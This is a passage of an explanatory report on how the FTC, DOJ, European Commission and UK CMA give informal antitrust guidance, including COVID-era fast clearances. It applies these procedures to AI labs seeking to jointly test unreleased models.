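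The FTC also amended its Rules of Practice in September 2026, partly to reflect a new American Competition Enforcement Division, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Amends Rules of Practice, Creates American Competition Enforcement Division* (2026). One of the notices, the FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2026), removes a requirement that some former employees get clearance before working on certain matters. The agency said the requirement made it harder to hire economists and technologists. The change could matter indirectly to AI developers, because the FTC would need both to review a request about unreleased AI models.

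Separately, the FTC and the DOJ opened a joint inquiry on February 23, 2026, into general guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to Keller and Heckman's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations*.

### A Commission the president can replace

Congress designed the FTC to be less dependent on the White House than the DOJ is. It has up to five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can be from the same party. By statute, the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. A new president therefore couldn't immediately replace the people who had voted for an opinion.

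President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. That left only three Republicans on the Commission while the courts considered the dismissals, according to Debevoise's *Federal Trade Commission Bureau of Consumer Protection Under the Second Trump Administration* (2025). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court allowed the president to remove FTC commissioners, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (July 14, 2026)*. Trump nominated Mufarrige to the Commission in November 2026, according to Appel's *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner* (2026).

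The ruling doesn't alter sections 1.1 to 1.4, and the Commission could already reconsider its advice. But it weakens one of the better reasons to prefer a Commission opinion to a DOJ letter, which was that several commissioners with fixed terms would have to change their minds or leave before the agency changed its position. A president who dislikes an opinion can now replace the commissioners who support it. This matters more for AI than for doctors' networks in Oklahoma, because presidents are likely to have strong views on whether AI companies should slow down together.

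The effect on staff opinions is smaller, since the commissioners never formally approved them. Closer White House control may also make the FTC and the DOJ more consistent with each other within one administration. A lab planning a testing programme lasting many years would still have to expect that either agency's position could change after the next presidential election, or sooner.

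## When will the European Commission issue a guidance letter?

The European Commission issues a guidance letter about a company's agreement only if the law on the point is unsettled and it thinks a public answer would be useful. It issued its first two letters under the current rules in July 2025, and no others appear to be public as of early December 2026. Before 2004, companies could ask the Commission to approve their agreements. The current procedure is narrow largely because the EU doesn't want to bring that system back.

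### From approval to self-assessment

Under Regulation 17 of 1962, companies notified restrictive agreements to the Commission and asked for an exemption under Article 101(3), which only the Commission could grant. A company with a doubtful agreement therefore had a good reason to notify it. Regulation 1/2003 replaced this system on 1 May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements, and national competition authorities and courts apply the rules alongside the Commission, as the law firm Linklaters explains.

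An agreement that meets the conditions of Article 101(3) is valid without prior approval. If someone later challenges the agreement, the company has to prove that it meets those conditions.

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) explains that the Commission can concentrate on the most serious infringements now that companies no longer notify it of their agreements. It also says that companies can reliably assess the vast majority of agreements themselves, using court rulings, guidelines and block exemptions (regulations that exempt a whole category of agreements on set conditions). These texts give AI developers some help. For example, the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors cover information exchange and joint standards, but they don't deal specifically with rivals testing each other's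 unreleased models.

Regulation 1/2003 left the Commission one way to clear an agreement formally. Under Article 10, it can decide that Article 101 doesn't apply because the agreement doesn't restrict competition or because it meets the four conditions. Companies can't apply for such a decision, because the Commission acts on its own initiative and only where the public interest requires it. The regulation reserves the power for exceptional cases, and by 2022 the Commission had apparently never used it, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (2022). AI safety might be a good reason to start using it, but a lab would be unwise to count on getting a decision.

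The Commission also published a notice in 2004 that let companies ask for informal guidance on new questions. Agence Europe's *Call for feedback on revised antitrust informal guidance notice* reports that the Commission never issued guidance under that notice. The conditions were demanding, and the Commission read them strictly. It did send comfort letters under a separate framework during the COVID-19 pandemic, starting with one to Medicines for Europe in April 2020.

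### What the 2022 notice changed

The Commission replaced the 2004 notice on 3 October 2022. Under the old notice, it could issue a guidance letter only if existing law and guidance offered "no clarification" of the question. The most useful change is that it can now issue one if they don't offer enough clarification. ETNO, a trade association of European telecoms operators, called this the main achievement of the draft notice because it would cover companies that are still uncertain despite existing guidance.

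Most AI developers are in that position. Plenty of general guidance exists on how competitors may exchange information, so under the old wording the Commission could have pointed to it and refused to say more.

The 2004 notice limited guidance to cases that needed no further fact-finding. The Commission can now ask applicants for more information and, in exceptional cases, ask others too. It can also now consider whether an agreement's aims fit its own priorities or the EU's interests. This gives it a reason to answer requests about policies it wants to promote, though it may make the procedure less useful to everyone else.

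Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any* (2022) objects that the criteria are still strict and that meeting them only entitles a company to apply. The Commission's record since then mostly supports this criticism. It took nearly three years to issue its first letters, and it has issued only two in four years, far fewer than even the modest numbers issued by the US agencies.

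### From the request to the letter

A company can first discuss its plans informally and in confidence with the Commission's competition department. Once it files a formal request, the Commission makes a preliminary assessment, and the request must pass two tests:

- **Novelty.** The agreement raises a question that EU law, court rulings, earlier decisions and published guidance don't answer clearly enough.
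- **Interest in an answer.** A public answer would add to legal certainty. The Commission considers one or more of four factors: the economic importance of the goods or services, especially to consumers; the relevance of the agreement's aims to its priorities or the EU's interests; the size of the companies' investments; and how common such agreements are or could become.

Even then, the Commission answers only if doing so is compatible with its enforcement priorities. No company has a right to a letter.

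Joint testing of unreleased AI models would very likely pass the novelty test, and the investment involved and its economic importance also favor guidance. The political factor is harder to predict. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so labs could argue that joint testing serves an aim of EU law. But the Commission may not agree that rivals need to work together to achieve it. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, has suggested that competition reduces the risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

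The Commission won't consider hypothetical questions, and companies that ask about a future agreement must have reached a sufficiently advanced stage of planning. It also won't issue letters about agreements that the parties have stopped carrying out, so OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't get one about their summer 2025 tests. But companies can ask about an arrangement already in operation, which neither US agency allows. Labs could therefore start with a cautious version of a testing programme and ask for guidance once they knew what information it produced.

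The Commission will also normally refuse a request if the same or a similar question is pending before the EU's Court of Justice, or if the agreement itself is the subject of proceedings before the Commission or before a court or competition authority in a member state. This second rule doesn't cover the subscribers' lawsuit in California, but it would cover a similar lawsuit in Germany or the Netherlands. An opponent of a testing agreement might therefore be able to block a letter by suing in a member state first.

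Requesting a guidance letter takes a lot of work. Applicants must identify every company involved, list their specific questions and provide full information with the relevant documents. They must also write their own assessment of why the question is novel, why a public answer would help, and how Article 101 applies to the agreement. This gives the Commission a draft answer from the people who want the agreement cleared, which probably saves it time. But a careful assessment must also identify how the agreement might harm competition, and the Commission keeps the assessment.

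Applicants can withdraw a request at any time, but the Commission can still use the information they submitted to open a case against them. It can also share the request with national competition authorities. Details of an AI lab's unreleased models might therefore reach officials in several countries, although professional secrecy rules apply.

The notice sets no fixed deadline. The Commission promises its best efforts to tell applicants within a reasonable time what it intends to do, and it informs them in writing if it won't issue a letter. It publishes the letters it issues, after agreeing with the applicants on a version without business secrets. The notice has no rule on publishing requests that the Commission turns down, so a lab that gets no letter may avoid the publicity of an unfavourable FTC opinion.

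A guidance letter summarises the facts and gives the Commission's main legal reasons. It may answer only some of the questions, expire after a set time, or depend on particular facts staying the same. The Commission will not, in principle, fine an applicant for anything it did while relying on the letter in good faith. But it can reopen the matter, and the letter doesn't bind national authorities or courts. The protection from fines covers only applicants, so every lab in a testing programme has reason to sign the request.

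### Electric vehicles for ports

APM Terminals, part of the shipping group Maersk, asked for guidance in December 2024. It and several other port operators wanted to replace the diesel vehicles that move containers around their terminals with battery-electric ones. A&L Goodbody's *A Turning Point for Sustainability Cooperation under Competition Law* (2025) explains that they had been held back because electric vehicles cost more to buy and one supplier's charging equipment didn't work with another's.

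The operators proposed to pool part of their future demand and agree on minimum technical specifications. Manufacturers would then have a better idea of how many vehicles they could sell, and common charging requirements would make it easier to mix suppliers.

Competitors that buy together can cause two kinds of harm. They may become powerful enough to squeeze their suppliers, and they may learn about each other's costs and plans. The Commission found that the scheme raised no competition concerns, as long as the operators accepted three safeguards, which Claude, Fearns and colleagues (2025), in *Is Coordination Between Competitors Sustainable Under EU Antitrust Law?*, summarise:

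- Each operator must stay free to buy vehicles on its own.
- The operators must cap the share of demand that they pool.
- They may exchange competitively sensitive information only as far as strictly necessary.

The guidance lasts five years and covers only the European Economic Area, according to Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications*. Five years would be long enough for a standing arrangement between AI labs, but at the current pace of development, the models in the fifth year would be very different from those described in the request.

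The closest equivalent in AI would be a plan by several labs to hire outside testers jointly or agree on minimum specifications for a secure testing facility. The letter's reasoning would apply quite well to both. Labs that want to test each other's models directly could at least adopt the letter's limit on sharing information.

### Patent licences for cars

The second request, also from December 2024, came from BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp. They wanted to negotiate together, through the Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group, for licences to standard-essential patents, which cover technology that a product must use to comply with a technical standard. Carmakers need these licences because modern cars connect to mobile networks.

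The Commission treated the group much like a joint purchasing scheme. It thought the members were unlikely to have a combined market share above 15%. Even if they did, negotiating together shouldn't restrict competition, because the patents account for only a very small part of the price of the finished products, as Marchal reports in *European Commission clarifies rules for licencing negotiation groups*. The Commission therefore expected no anticompetitive effects in either patent licensing or the sale of vehicles and components.

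The conditions protect patent holders as well as competitors. The group has to stay open to other companies, and patent holders can refuse to negotiate with it or end negotiations at any time. Members do not exchange commercially sensitive information, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025).

Some people in the patent business see the letter as industrial policy. The blog ip fray's *EU Commission issues comfort letter to Automotive Licensing Negotiation Group* calls it policy-driven non-enforcement and reports that patent holders doubt the group is needed. Most of the car industry already has licences through Avanci, which licenses many holders' patents together, and there is hardly any litigation left to avoid. This suggests that the fit with EU policy helped the group get its letter, since a problem the market had mostly solved would otherwise be an odd choice for one of the first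 two letters. It doesn't show that the Commission got the law wrong.

AI labs can't rely on either of the Commission's main reasons. The leading developers' combined share of any market for advanced AI models would be far above 15%, and the models are the product they sell, not a minor component. Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment sustainability agreement* (2025) notes that both July letters concern purchasing and negotiation with suppliers. Under the 2022 notice, the Commission has not yet issued a letter about competitors cooperating on the products they sell.

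The Commission announced both letters on 9 July 2025, about seven months after the requests, which is a bit slower than a typical US business review. A&L Goodbody still calls the response reasonably prompt, and names AI as one of the sectors where companies might now ask for similar guidance. MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025) reports that the Commission published the text of the ports letter only on 3 September.

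### How the Commission weighs benefits against harm

Under Article 101, the Commission first considers whether an agreement restricts competition. If it does, the agreement is lawful only if it meets all four conditions in Article 101(3).

The car companies got their letter at the first stage, and the port operators seem to have too. The letters therefore show little about how the Commission would weigh a serious restriction against a serious public benefit.

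An opinion on French wine from the same month is more informative, although the Commission gave it under a special law for agriculture rather than the 2022 notice. Producers and buyers of environmentally certified wine wanted to set yearly guide prices for bulk sales. The prices would cover the costs of organic production, or of production under a French environmental label, plus a profit of up to 20%. EU legislators had already allowed some such farming agreements if they support environmental standards higher than the law requires. The Commission accepted the plan and found that any restriction of competition was indispensable to reaching those standards.

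The Commission's reasoning followed the four conditions closely. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that the Commission counted long-term environmental gains among the benefits to consumers and found no appreciable price increase. The review describes this as a sign of a more flexible approach to non-economic benefits. If that is right, the Commission is more likely to give AI labs credit for safety than a US court is, since a US court may refuse to consider it. But AI developers lack a statute like the one the wine producers relied on.

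Suppose two labs asked for guidance on testing each other's unreleased models, and the Commission decided the information exchange restricted competition. The labs would first need evidence that the tests improve the models. Their 2025 exercise could supply some if it led either company to find and fix problems its own staff had missed. A general claim that safety is important wouldn't be enough, because the Commission expects companies to be able to verify the benefits they claim.

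The labs would then have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefits. Users of a safer model benefit, but much of the value of preventing an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, goes to people who never use the model. In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepts benefits to wider society if the people who benefit substantially overlap with the consumers in the market concerned. AI developers have a fairly good argument that the two groups overlap, because so many people use their products.

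Indispensability would probably be the hardest requirement to meet. The Commission would ask why a direct competitor has to run the tests when an independent company or a government body could do so. Labs might answer that only another leading developer has the necessary expertise and computing power, which may be true for just some of the tests. They would also need to show that sharing each type of information is indispensable. An arrangement that sent raw results to an independent tester and only warnings to the rival would be much easier to defend.

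The labs should find it easier to show that competition would survive, since they would still compete on price, quality and release dates. This would be harder to show for an agreement among all the leading developers to delay new models, because it would suspend much of the competition that customers care about.

### National authorities and the coming reform

The 2022 notice also leaves national competition authorities free to give informal views. Germany's authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the car companies' negotiation group, a year before the Commission reached a similar conclusion, according to Noerr's *Update on Licensing Negotiation Groups* (2025). The Dutch authority has been a leader on sustainability agreements, and the law firm De Brauw (2025) describes the Commission as having played catch-up. AI labs might find it useful to talk to a national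 authority first, but because they sell their models across the EU, they would eventually want the Commission's view.

The Commission is now revising Regulation 1/2003. It consulted companies and others between July and October 2025. The topics in Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) mostly concern investigations, such as demands for information, digital inspections, faster decisions and access to files, and don't include guidance letters. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). As of early December 2026, there is no clear sign that the proposal has been published. Labs that want guidance in the next year or two will probably have to use the 2022 notice as it stands.

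## What advice can companies get from the UK Competition and Markets Authority?

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sometimes tells companies that it does not expect to act against their plan, but its only standing procedure for this covers environmental agreements. AI developers would have to rely on the CMA's general invitation to get in touch, under which it commits to much less. The CMA used to issue short-form opinions, which were more formal, but it stopped in June 2021.

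Much of this advice depends on section 9 of the Competition Act 1998, which exempts an agreement that restricts competition if it meets the same four conditions as Article 101(3) in EU law. Broadly, the agreement must bring benefits that consumers share, and it can't restrict competition more than is necessary to achieve those benefits.

### Short-form opinions

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which the CMA replaced in 2014, started short-form opinions as a trial after businesses told it that fear of breaking competition law was holding up useful collaborations. Competition Law Blog's *OFT's first competition advice* (2010) dates the first opinion to 27 April 2010.

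The opinion concerned two grocery wholesalers, Makro Self-Service and Palmer & Harvey, which wanted to buy together from suppliers they had in common. They asked whether this would restrict competition. The Office of Fair Trading's *OFT issues competition advice under new process* says it probably wouldn't, because the two companies wouldn't gain the power to raise prices or cut output when they sold to caterers and shops. Cheaper supplies might also let them compete harder on price. The OFT did worry about some of the information they planned to exchange, so before the opinion came out, the wholesalers agreed to give each other only general, aggregated data.

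The second, bolder opinion concerned wayleaves, the fees landowners charge for letting broadband cables cross their land. Separate negotiations with many owners were delaying rural broadband, so the National Farmers' Union and the Country Land and Business Association wanted to recommend one rate to all their members. The Register's *OFT makes special exemption for bumpkins' wayleave charges* (2012) reports that the rate would be lower than landowners were then getting, and that some might waive the fee in return for a connection.

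The OFT replied on 23 August 2012 that a trade association will usually break the law if it recommends fixed prices. But it thought this recommendation could qualify for exemption, because faster rural broadband could outweigh the loss of competition. It left the two associations to finish the assessment themselves.

So the OFT accepted that a public benefit might justify something very close to price fixing. That reasoning would appeal to AI developers, but the case was easier than theirs because the recommended price was lower than the existing one and broadband customers would get much of the benefit. If labs agreed to delay their models, their customers would lose something first, and the benefit would be much harder to measure.

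The CMA took over the trial in April 2014 and extended it to agreements between companies at different levels of a supply chain. Guidance from the CMA (2014) set these conditions:

- The agreement was a real plan that the parties had not yet put into effect.
- It raised a novel or unresolved question, and the answer would be useful to other businesses.
- It had a material link to the United Kingdom.
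- The parties discussed the request with the CMA beforehand and signed a joint statement of the facts.
- They let the CMA publish the statement and the opinion, without confidential details.

A plan by two AI labs to test each other's unreleased models would probably have met all five, though the labs might have disliked the last one. The CMA aimed to answer within two to three months. It relied on the facts as the parties stated them, reached no definitive conclusion on the law, and did not bind itself or the courts.

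The two to three months began only with the formal request, which the CMA invited once it had enough information to proceed. Reed Smith's *Short-form opinion on rural broadband wayleave rates* (2012) praises the OFT for answering the landowners in 34 days, but it also counts from the formal request, so the whole process presumably took longer.

Reed Smith counted two opinions by September 2012, and the CMA added none. When it withdrew the guidance on 15 June 2021, the CMA explained that it had received no application that met its criteria in the seven years it ran the trial. It wanted to spend its resources on its priorities after Brexit and the pandemic. It is unclear why demand was so low. Reed Smith mentions that some businesses and lawyers believed the process was too slow. Companies may also have seen little point in publishing their plans to get an opinion that still left them to judge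 the legality for themselves.

The CMA said it might still give non-binding views on novel questions "through opinions or other means". A lab could ask for such a view, but it would not have the timetable or published steps that the short-form process offered.

### The open door for environmental agreements

Two years later the CMA created a new procedure for environmental agreements. *Environmental sustainability agreements*, published on 12 October 2023, contains the CMA's Green Agreements Guidance, which explains how competitors can work together on environmental goals. Companies, trade associations and charities that are still unsure can ask for the CMA's view of their plan under the guidance's open-door policy.

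Applicants can talk to the CMA informally before submitting anything. They assess their own agreement, and the CMA does what it calls a light-touch review. The CMA relies on the facts applicants provide and on public information, and doesn't test their claims with other companies in the market. If it sees no problem, it replies that it would not expect to take enforcement action, and its letters can include an assurance about fines.

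The CMA has published at least four answers, all favourable. It publishes them "where appropriate", so the record may leave out plans it discouraged.

The CMA gave its first answer to the Fairtrade Foundation on 21 November 2023. Fairtrade wanted British grocery retailers to commit to buying extra bananas, coffee or cocoa from a pool of its producers for three to five years, which would give the producers the security to invest in less damaging ways of farming. The CMA (2023) saw little risk to competition, mainly because the scheme would cover less than 15% of British banana imports and smaller shares of cocoa and coffee. Each retailer would still set its own shop prices, and the retailers would share only their public commitment to take part. The CMA accepted that the fixed volumes and contract lengths limited the retailers' freedom, but it thought the scheme probably needed them.

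The CMA answered less than six weeks after the policy began. But the letter doesn't give the date of Fairtrade's request, and the two sides may have started talking earlier.

WWF-UK, the conservation charity, proposed that grocery retailers require the suppliers responsible for at least 80% of their supply-chain emissions to set net-zero targets, up from an existing goal of 50%. According to Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers*, the CMA considered the risk that some suppliers would leave the market but thought serious harm unlikely, because some suppliers wouldn't need targets and retailers had their own reasons to keep suppliers competing.

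But the CMA couldn't reach a firm conclusion without knowing which suppliers the plan would affect, so it then considered the section 9 exemption. *Informal guidance on WWF's proposal* (2024) says that the CMA would not expect to act. The CMA asks retailers to come back if they receive credible evidence of a significant problem. It published the guidance on 20 March 2024, again without saying when it received the request.

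AI labs would welcome the CMA's willingness to answer despite these gaps, because they couldn't predict exactly what joint tests would reveal either.

### One recommended assessor

The third case is the most useful for AI because it concerns a shared assessment system. The Builders Merchants Federation, a trade association with about a thousand member companies, wanted merchants to assess their suppliers' environmental and social records in the same way. It planned to introduce a standard questionnaire and recommend one platform, initially run by Verisio, to process the answers. Merchants could use other platforms, and each would decide for itself which suppliers to buy from.

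The CMA (2025) worried less about the merchants than about Verisio's competitors. If most of the industry followed the recommendation, rival assessors might lose access to the market, and Verisio could then raise its fees or let its service get worse. After talking to the CMA, the federation added several safeguards. It would:

- open its recommendation to competition within 24 months, and regularly after that
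- make the questionnaire available to everyone, including rival assessors
- let suppliers and merchants take their data to another assessor at no extra cost

The CMA concluded that the remaining risk was probably low. It couldn't be sure that the safeguards would fully work, so it also considered the section 9 exemption, which companies must prove they qualify for. A light-touch review couldn't settle whether they did, but the CMA found "plausible reasons to believe" that the platform would bring benefits, including for the climate, and that these could offset any harm. On that basis, it said it did not expect to act.

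The federation first asked on 13 February 2024, submitted a revised plan on 9 June and got its answer on 28 March 2025, more than thirteen months after the first request and more than nine after the revision. Guidance under the open-door policy can therefore take longer than the European Commission took to issue its first two guidance letters. Part of the federation's wait went into improving the plan, which may have justified the delay.

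If the leading labs agreed on a common set of tests for dangerous capabilities and recommended one company to run them, the CMA would probably raise the same concern about other testing companies. The labs could offer similar safeguards, such as reopening the choice of tester every two years and letting each lab take its past results to another tester. It would be harder to share the tests the way the questionnaire was shared, because developers who saw the full tests could train their models to pass them. The labs might instead give the tests to any qualified tester that agreed to keep them confidential.

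The fourth answer, in January 2026, went to 3Keel, which runs a scheme called Landscape Enterprise Networks. Businesses in the scheme jointly pay for farming methods that restore soil and nature. The CMA's *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme* covers who can join, the use of guide prices and the risk that companies might coordinate through 3Keel. The CMA did not expect to act against the framework, provided 3Keel kept to certain conditions. It left the companies to assess each joint purchase or sale themselves. If AI labs asked about a standing forum for safety work, the CMA might similarly clear the forum's rules and leave the labs' lawyers to assess each exchange of information.

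### Why AI safety doesn't qualify

The CMA's open-door policy covers only environmental sustainability. Freshfields explains that agreements with broader social aims get neither informal guidance nor protection under the policy. Even in cases it accepted, the CMA set aside the non-environmental benefits that Fairtrade's scheme might bring to producers, and the builders' merchants' other goals, which included preventing bribery. Labs could use the policy for an agreement to cut their data centres' electricity or water use, but not for one about dangerous models.

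The CMA appears to have no comparable policy for AI safety. It could write one, since no statute confines this kind of guidance to the environment. It is harder to say how the CMA would count the benefits. In the builders' merchants case, it counted climate benefits for UK consumers generally as well as benefits for the merchants' own customers. Labs would want it to likewise count the benefits of their safety work to people who aren't their customers.

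The CMA has been cautious about extending its approach on climate change to other issues. Freshfields reports that the CMA saw many similarities between climate change and biodiversity loss, but noted that biodiversity loss has more varied causes and promised only to keep the point under review. The causes of AI accidents and misuse are at least as varied as those of biodiversity loss, and estimates of the harm are much less certain than estimates of carbon emissions.

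### A wider invitation since 2025

Companies in any sector can still approach the CMA informally, and it has become noticeably more interested in hearing from them since the government's strategic steer of May 2025, which set out the priorities ministers want it to consider. The steer made economic growth the main goal and told the CMA to focus on eight sectors, including digital and technologies, according to Bird & Bird's *Where is the CMA headed*. It did not change competition law, and the CMA still decides its cases independently.

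In August 2025, the CMA's *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) invited companies to report cases where legal uncertainty was putting them off a beneficial collaboration. The CMA can't give them legal advice and warns that it is unlikely to act in every case. It is particularly interested in the eight sectors. In November, the CMA (2025) promised in its strategy for 2026 to 2029 to step up its work on "legitimate, pro-growth business collaboration". Cooley's *UK Competition and Consumer Regulator Sets Key Regulatory Priorities for 2026* (2026) reports that the CMA's latest annual plan repeats this aim and the focus on the eight sectors.

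In a letter to a government minister on 20 January 2026, the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said companies should first assess their own plan and believe that it has a wider benefit, such as more investment or innovation. Cardell (2026) also lists the areas where the CMA has already helped, which include universities, recruitment and medicines but not AI safety.

In most of these cases, the CMA answered a whole sector instead of one applicant. For example, it published guidance in 2026 on how universities can work together, though Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* finds that this largely restates existing law. The CMA went further in a November 2023 statement on medicines, saying it would not prioritise investigations into specific forms of cooperation between drug companies whose medicines patients take in combination.

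AI labs should probably ask for something like the medicines statement. The CMA could say it would not prioritise investigating labs that share the results of specified safety tests, as long as they keep those results from their product and pricing teams. Labs that met the conditions later could also rely on the statement, whereas a US business review letter covers only the companies that asked for it. The statement would only set out the CMA's priorities, so it wouldn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. Only ministers could exclude such agreements from the prohibition, as they did for some agreements during the pandemic.

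The labs would need evidence that legal uncertainty is stopping them, which should be easier to produce for one planned testing programme than for safety cooperation in general. They would also have to explain how safety supports growth. For joint testing, they could plausibly argue that businesses will adopt AI faster if they trust the tests behind it. A coordinated slowdown would fit poorly with a policy meant to speed up investment and innovation.

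The CMA also plans to put British interests first. Under its strategy, it will consider whether action by authorities abroad already addresses its concerns, and will avoid unnecessary duplication. It might therefore leave a request from two San Francisco companies to the American agencies. London-based Google DeepMind would have a better chance of getting the CMA's attention.

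## What did the COVID-19 emergency show about fast clearance?

In spring 2020, competition authorities that usually took months to answer companies began answering in days. The DOJ cleared a plan by five rival medical distributors five days after they asked, and the European Commission cleared one by medicine manufacturers after two days. This was easier than it would be for AI because governments had declared an emergency and were often directing the cooperation themselves, and the companies were nearly always trying to supply more of something scarce.

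### The seven-day procedure

The DOJ and the FTC announced the faster US procedure on March 24, 2020, in their *Joint Antitrust Statement Regarding COVID-19*. They said they would aim to answer requests about public health and safety within seven calendar days of receiving all the information they needed.

The DOJ also asked for much less paperwork than usual. A company could email a description of the plan, copies of any agreements, the names of its main expected customers and whatever it knew about other suppliers. Staff could take further details by phone. The DOJ's answer applied for one year, and companies could ask for a renewal.

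The agencies listed kinds of cooperation that companies could usually begin without asking, such as joint research and sharing technical know-how (rather than data on a company's own prices, wages, output or costs). They based the list partly on collaboration guidelines from 2000, which they have since withdrawn. They also warned that they would still pursue companies that agreed to raise prices, lower wages, cut output or reduce quality.

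The agencies created this procedure by announcing it, under rules they already had. They could presumably offer AI developers something similar without new legislation.

### Medical supplies under government direction

McKesson, Cardinal Health, Owens & Minor, Medline and Henry Schein are competing distributors of medical supplies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, and the health department asked them for help. On March 30, the companies asked to work together on finding and delivering masks, gowns, gloves and medicines, and they received an answer on April 4. In one project, the government organised flights to bring in supplies from abroad because ships were too slow.

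The Department of Justice's letter to McKesson and the other distributors (2020) explains that antitrust law doesn't apply to federal agencies. Courts extend this immunity to companies only when a clearly defined federal policy or an agreement with an agency compels what they do, and an agency supervises it. Most of the distributors' plan passed this test, since FEMA would direct any decisions about prices or about who got which supplies.

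The distributors also needed to talk when no official was present. The DOJ accepted this because they promised to:

- use the cooperation only to further government policy, and never to raise prices or reduce output or quality
- make all reasonable efforts to give competitively sensitive information only to the agency that requested it
- end the cooperation once the shortages were over, and tell the DOJ in writing
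- work with the DOJ on locking away any sensitive material left over

The review was probably fast largely because the DOJ's antitrust lawyers regularly attended meetings about the effort and had watched the plan in operation. To review it, the DOJ had to set aside its usual rule against reviewing conduct that has already begun.

AmerisourceBergen, another distributor, requested a letter on April 14 and got a favourable one on April 20. It would work with the other five under nearly the same conditions, though it wouldn't help the government with price terms. Its tasks included delivering donated hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that doctors were then trying against COVID-19. According to the Department of Justice's letter to AmerisourceBergen (2020), the government told the company where to send its share but didn't reveal its instructions to other distributors. The company was still negotiating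 its written agreement with the government, but the DOJ was satisfied because the company was acting under federal direction in a clearly defined programme.

Both letters were set to expire after a year, in April 2021, unless the companies renewed them. The law firm White & Case, in *For COVID-19 Competitor Collaborations*, called this kind of protection easy to get and likely effective.

### Unsaleable hogs

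The request that looked most like a cut in output came from the National Pork Producers Council, which represents hog farmers. Meat plants had closed or slowed down, and hogs were growing too big for the plants' equipment. Many farmers planned to kill animals they could neither sell nor afford to keep. The council wanted to help the US Department of Agriculture organise the killing and to advise its members on methods.

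The Department of Justice's letter to the National Pork Producers Council (2020) came on May 15, a week after the request, and also lasted a year. Antitrust enforcers would normally worry about an industry body helping its members destroy their products, but the DOJ understood that farmers would kill only the hogs that plant closures had made unsaleable. The Agriculture Department would direct farmers to suitable facilities, and each farmer would decide alone how many hogs to kill. The council could share advice on methods, equipment and rules, but the letter didn't cover sharing competitively sensitive information. The DOJ said it would have serious concerns if meat processors, for example, coordinated to restrict output.

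AI labs that agreed to delay their models would be holding back products that customers do want. The pork letter offers them little help.

### Factory capacity for new antibodies

On July 15, Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK asked to share information about making monoclonal antibodies, which are copies of natural proteins that can target a virus. The DOJ answered eight days later, on July 23. It may still have met its seven-day target, because the seven days began only once it had all the information it needed.

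Few factories could make monoclonal antibodies on a large scale, and preparing a factory for a new antibody could take several months. Companies normally didn't start preparing until a drug was in advanced testing. The Department of Justice's letter to Eli Lilly and the other companies (2020) cites an estimate that US patients would need at least 25 million doses of COVID-19 antibodies. Companies had sold about 53 million doses of all monoclonal antibodies in the US in 2019.

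The six companies would tell one another how much factory capacity each was willing to set aside for COVID-19 antibodies, and when it would be available. They would also share technical details of their factories and manufacturing processes, and information about raw materials. They agreed not to share:

- prices, production costs or the terms of supply contracts
- research, sales or marketing plans
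- capacity or output for their other antibody medicines

Each company would make its own decisions about investment and customers. The companies had been working with the health department, but the government wasn't running the exchange, so the DOJ applied the ordinary rule of reason. It recognised that rivals can use capacity information to restrict output, but it expected this exchange to increase output, because a company with a successful drug could use the information to find another company's factory to make it in. The letter lasted until July 2021, and the companies had promised to stop sharing information sooner if the crisis ended.

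This letter is the most useful of the emergency letters for AI labs that want to test each other's unreleased models. The DOJ let competitors share sensitive technical information about unreleased products without a government official in charge. But it was reassured that the companies weren't collaborating on research and would keep competing to develop the best treatment. Labs testing each other's models would find it harder to keep research plans out of the exchange.

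### Safety guidance and quality standards

The ecoHair Braiders Association wanted to advise hair braiders on working safely during the pandemic. Its roughly 350 members made up fewer than 10% of Minnesota's braiders and fewer than 1% of those in any other state. The advice was voluntary, and the association wouldn't punish anyone who ignored it. Braiders who followed it might offer fewer appointments so that people in a salon could keep apart. In its letter to the ecoHair Braiders Association (2020), the Department of Justice accepted that this could reduce output in the short term, but reasoned that it could also help salons reopen sooner and more safely, which would eventually increase output.

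The DOJ expressed no opinion on whether the safety measures were effective. It could likewise clear a set of safety practices shared by AI labs without deciding whether the practices make models safer.

The braiders got their letter on October 27, 2020, but it took more than a week because the DOJ decided that their request didn't call for seven-day review. The DOJ's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* nevertheless says staff met the seven-day target in all six expedited reviews, though the letter is probably better evidence of how the braiders' request was handled.

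The sixth letter, in January 2021, went to four companies that make medicines from blood plasma. They wanted to help a federal agency design quality standards for plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19. The Department of Justice explained that blood banks were collecting this plasma for transfusions, and that with the right standards the companies could also use it to make medicines. The obvious parallel is AI labs helping a government body write common tests for dangerous capabilities.

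That sort of help may not require an emergency. In its letter to the medical distributors, the DOJ cited a favourable response it gave in 1993 to a working group on tests for the contents of smokeless tobacco. The health department had asked for the group, and the DOJ thought the group was unlikely to harm competition.

### The European Commission's temporary rules

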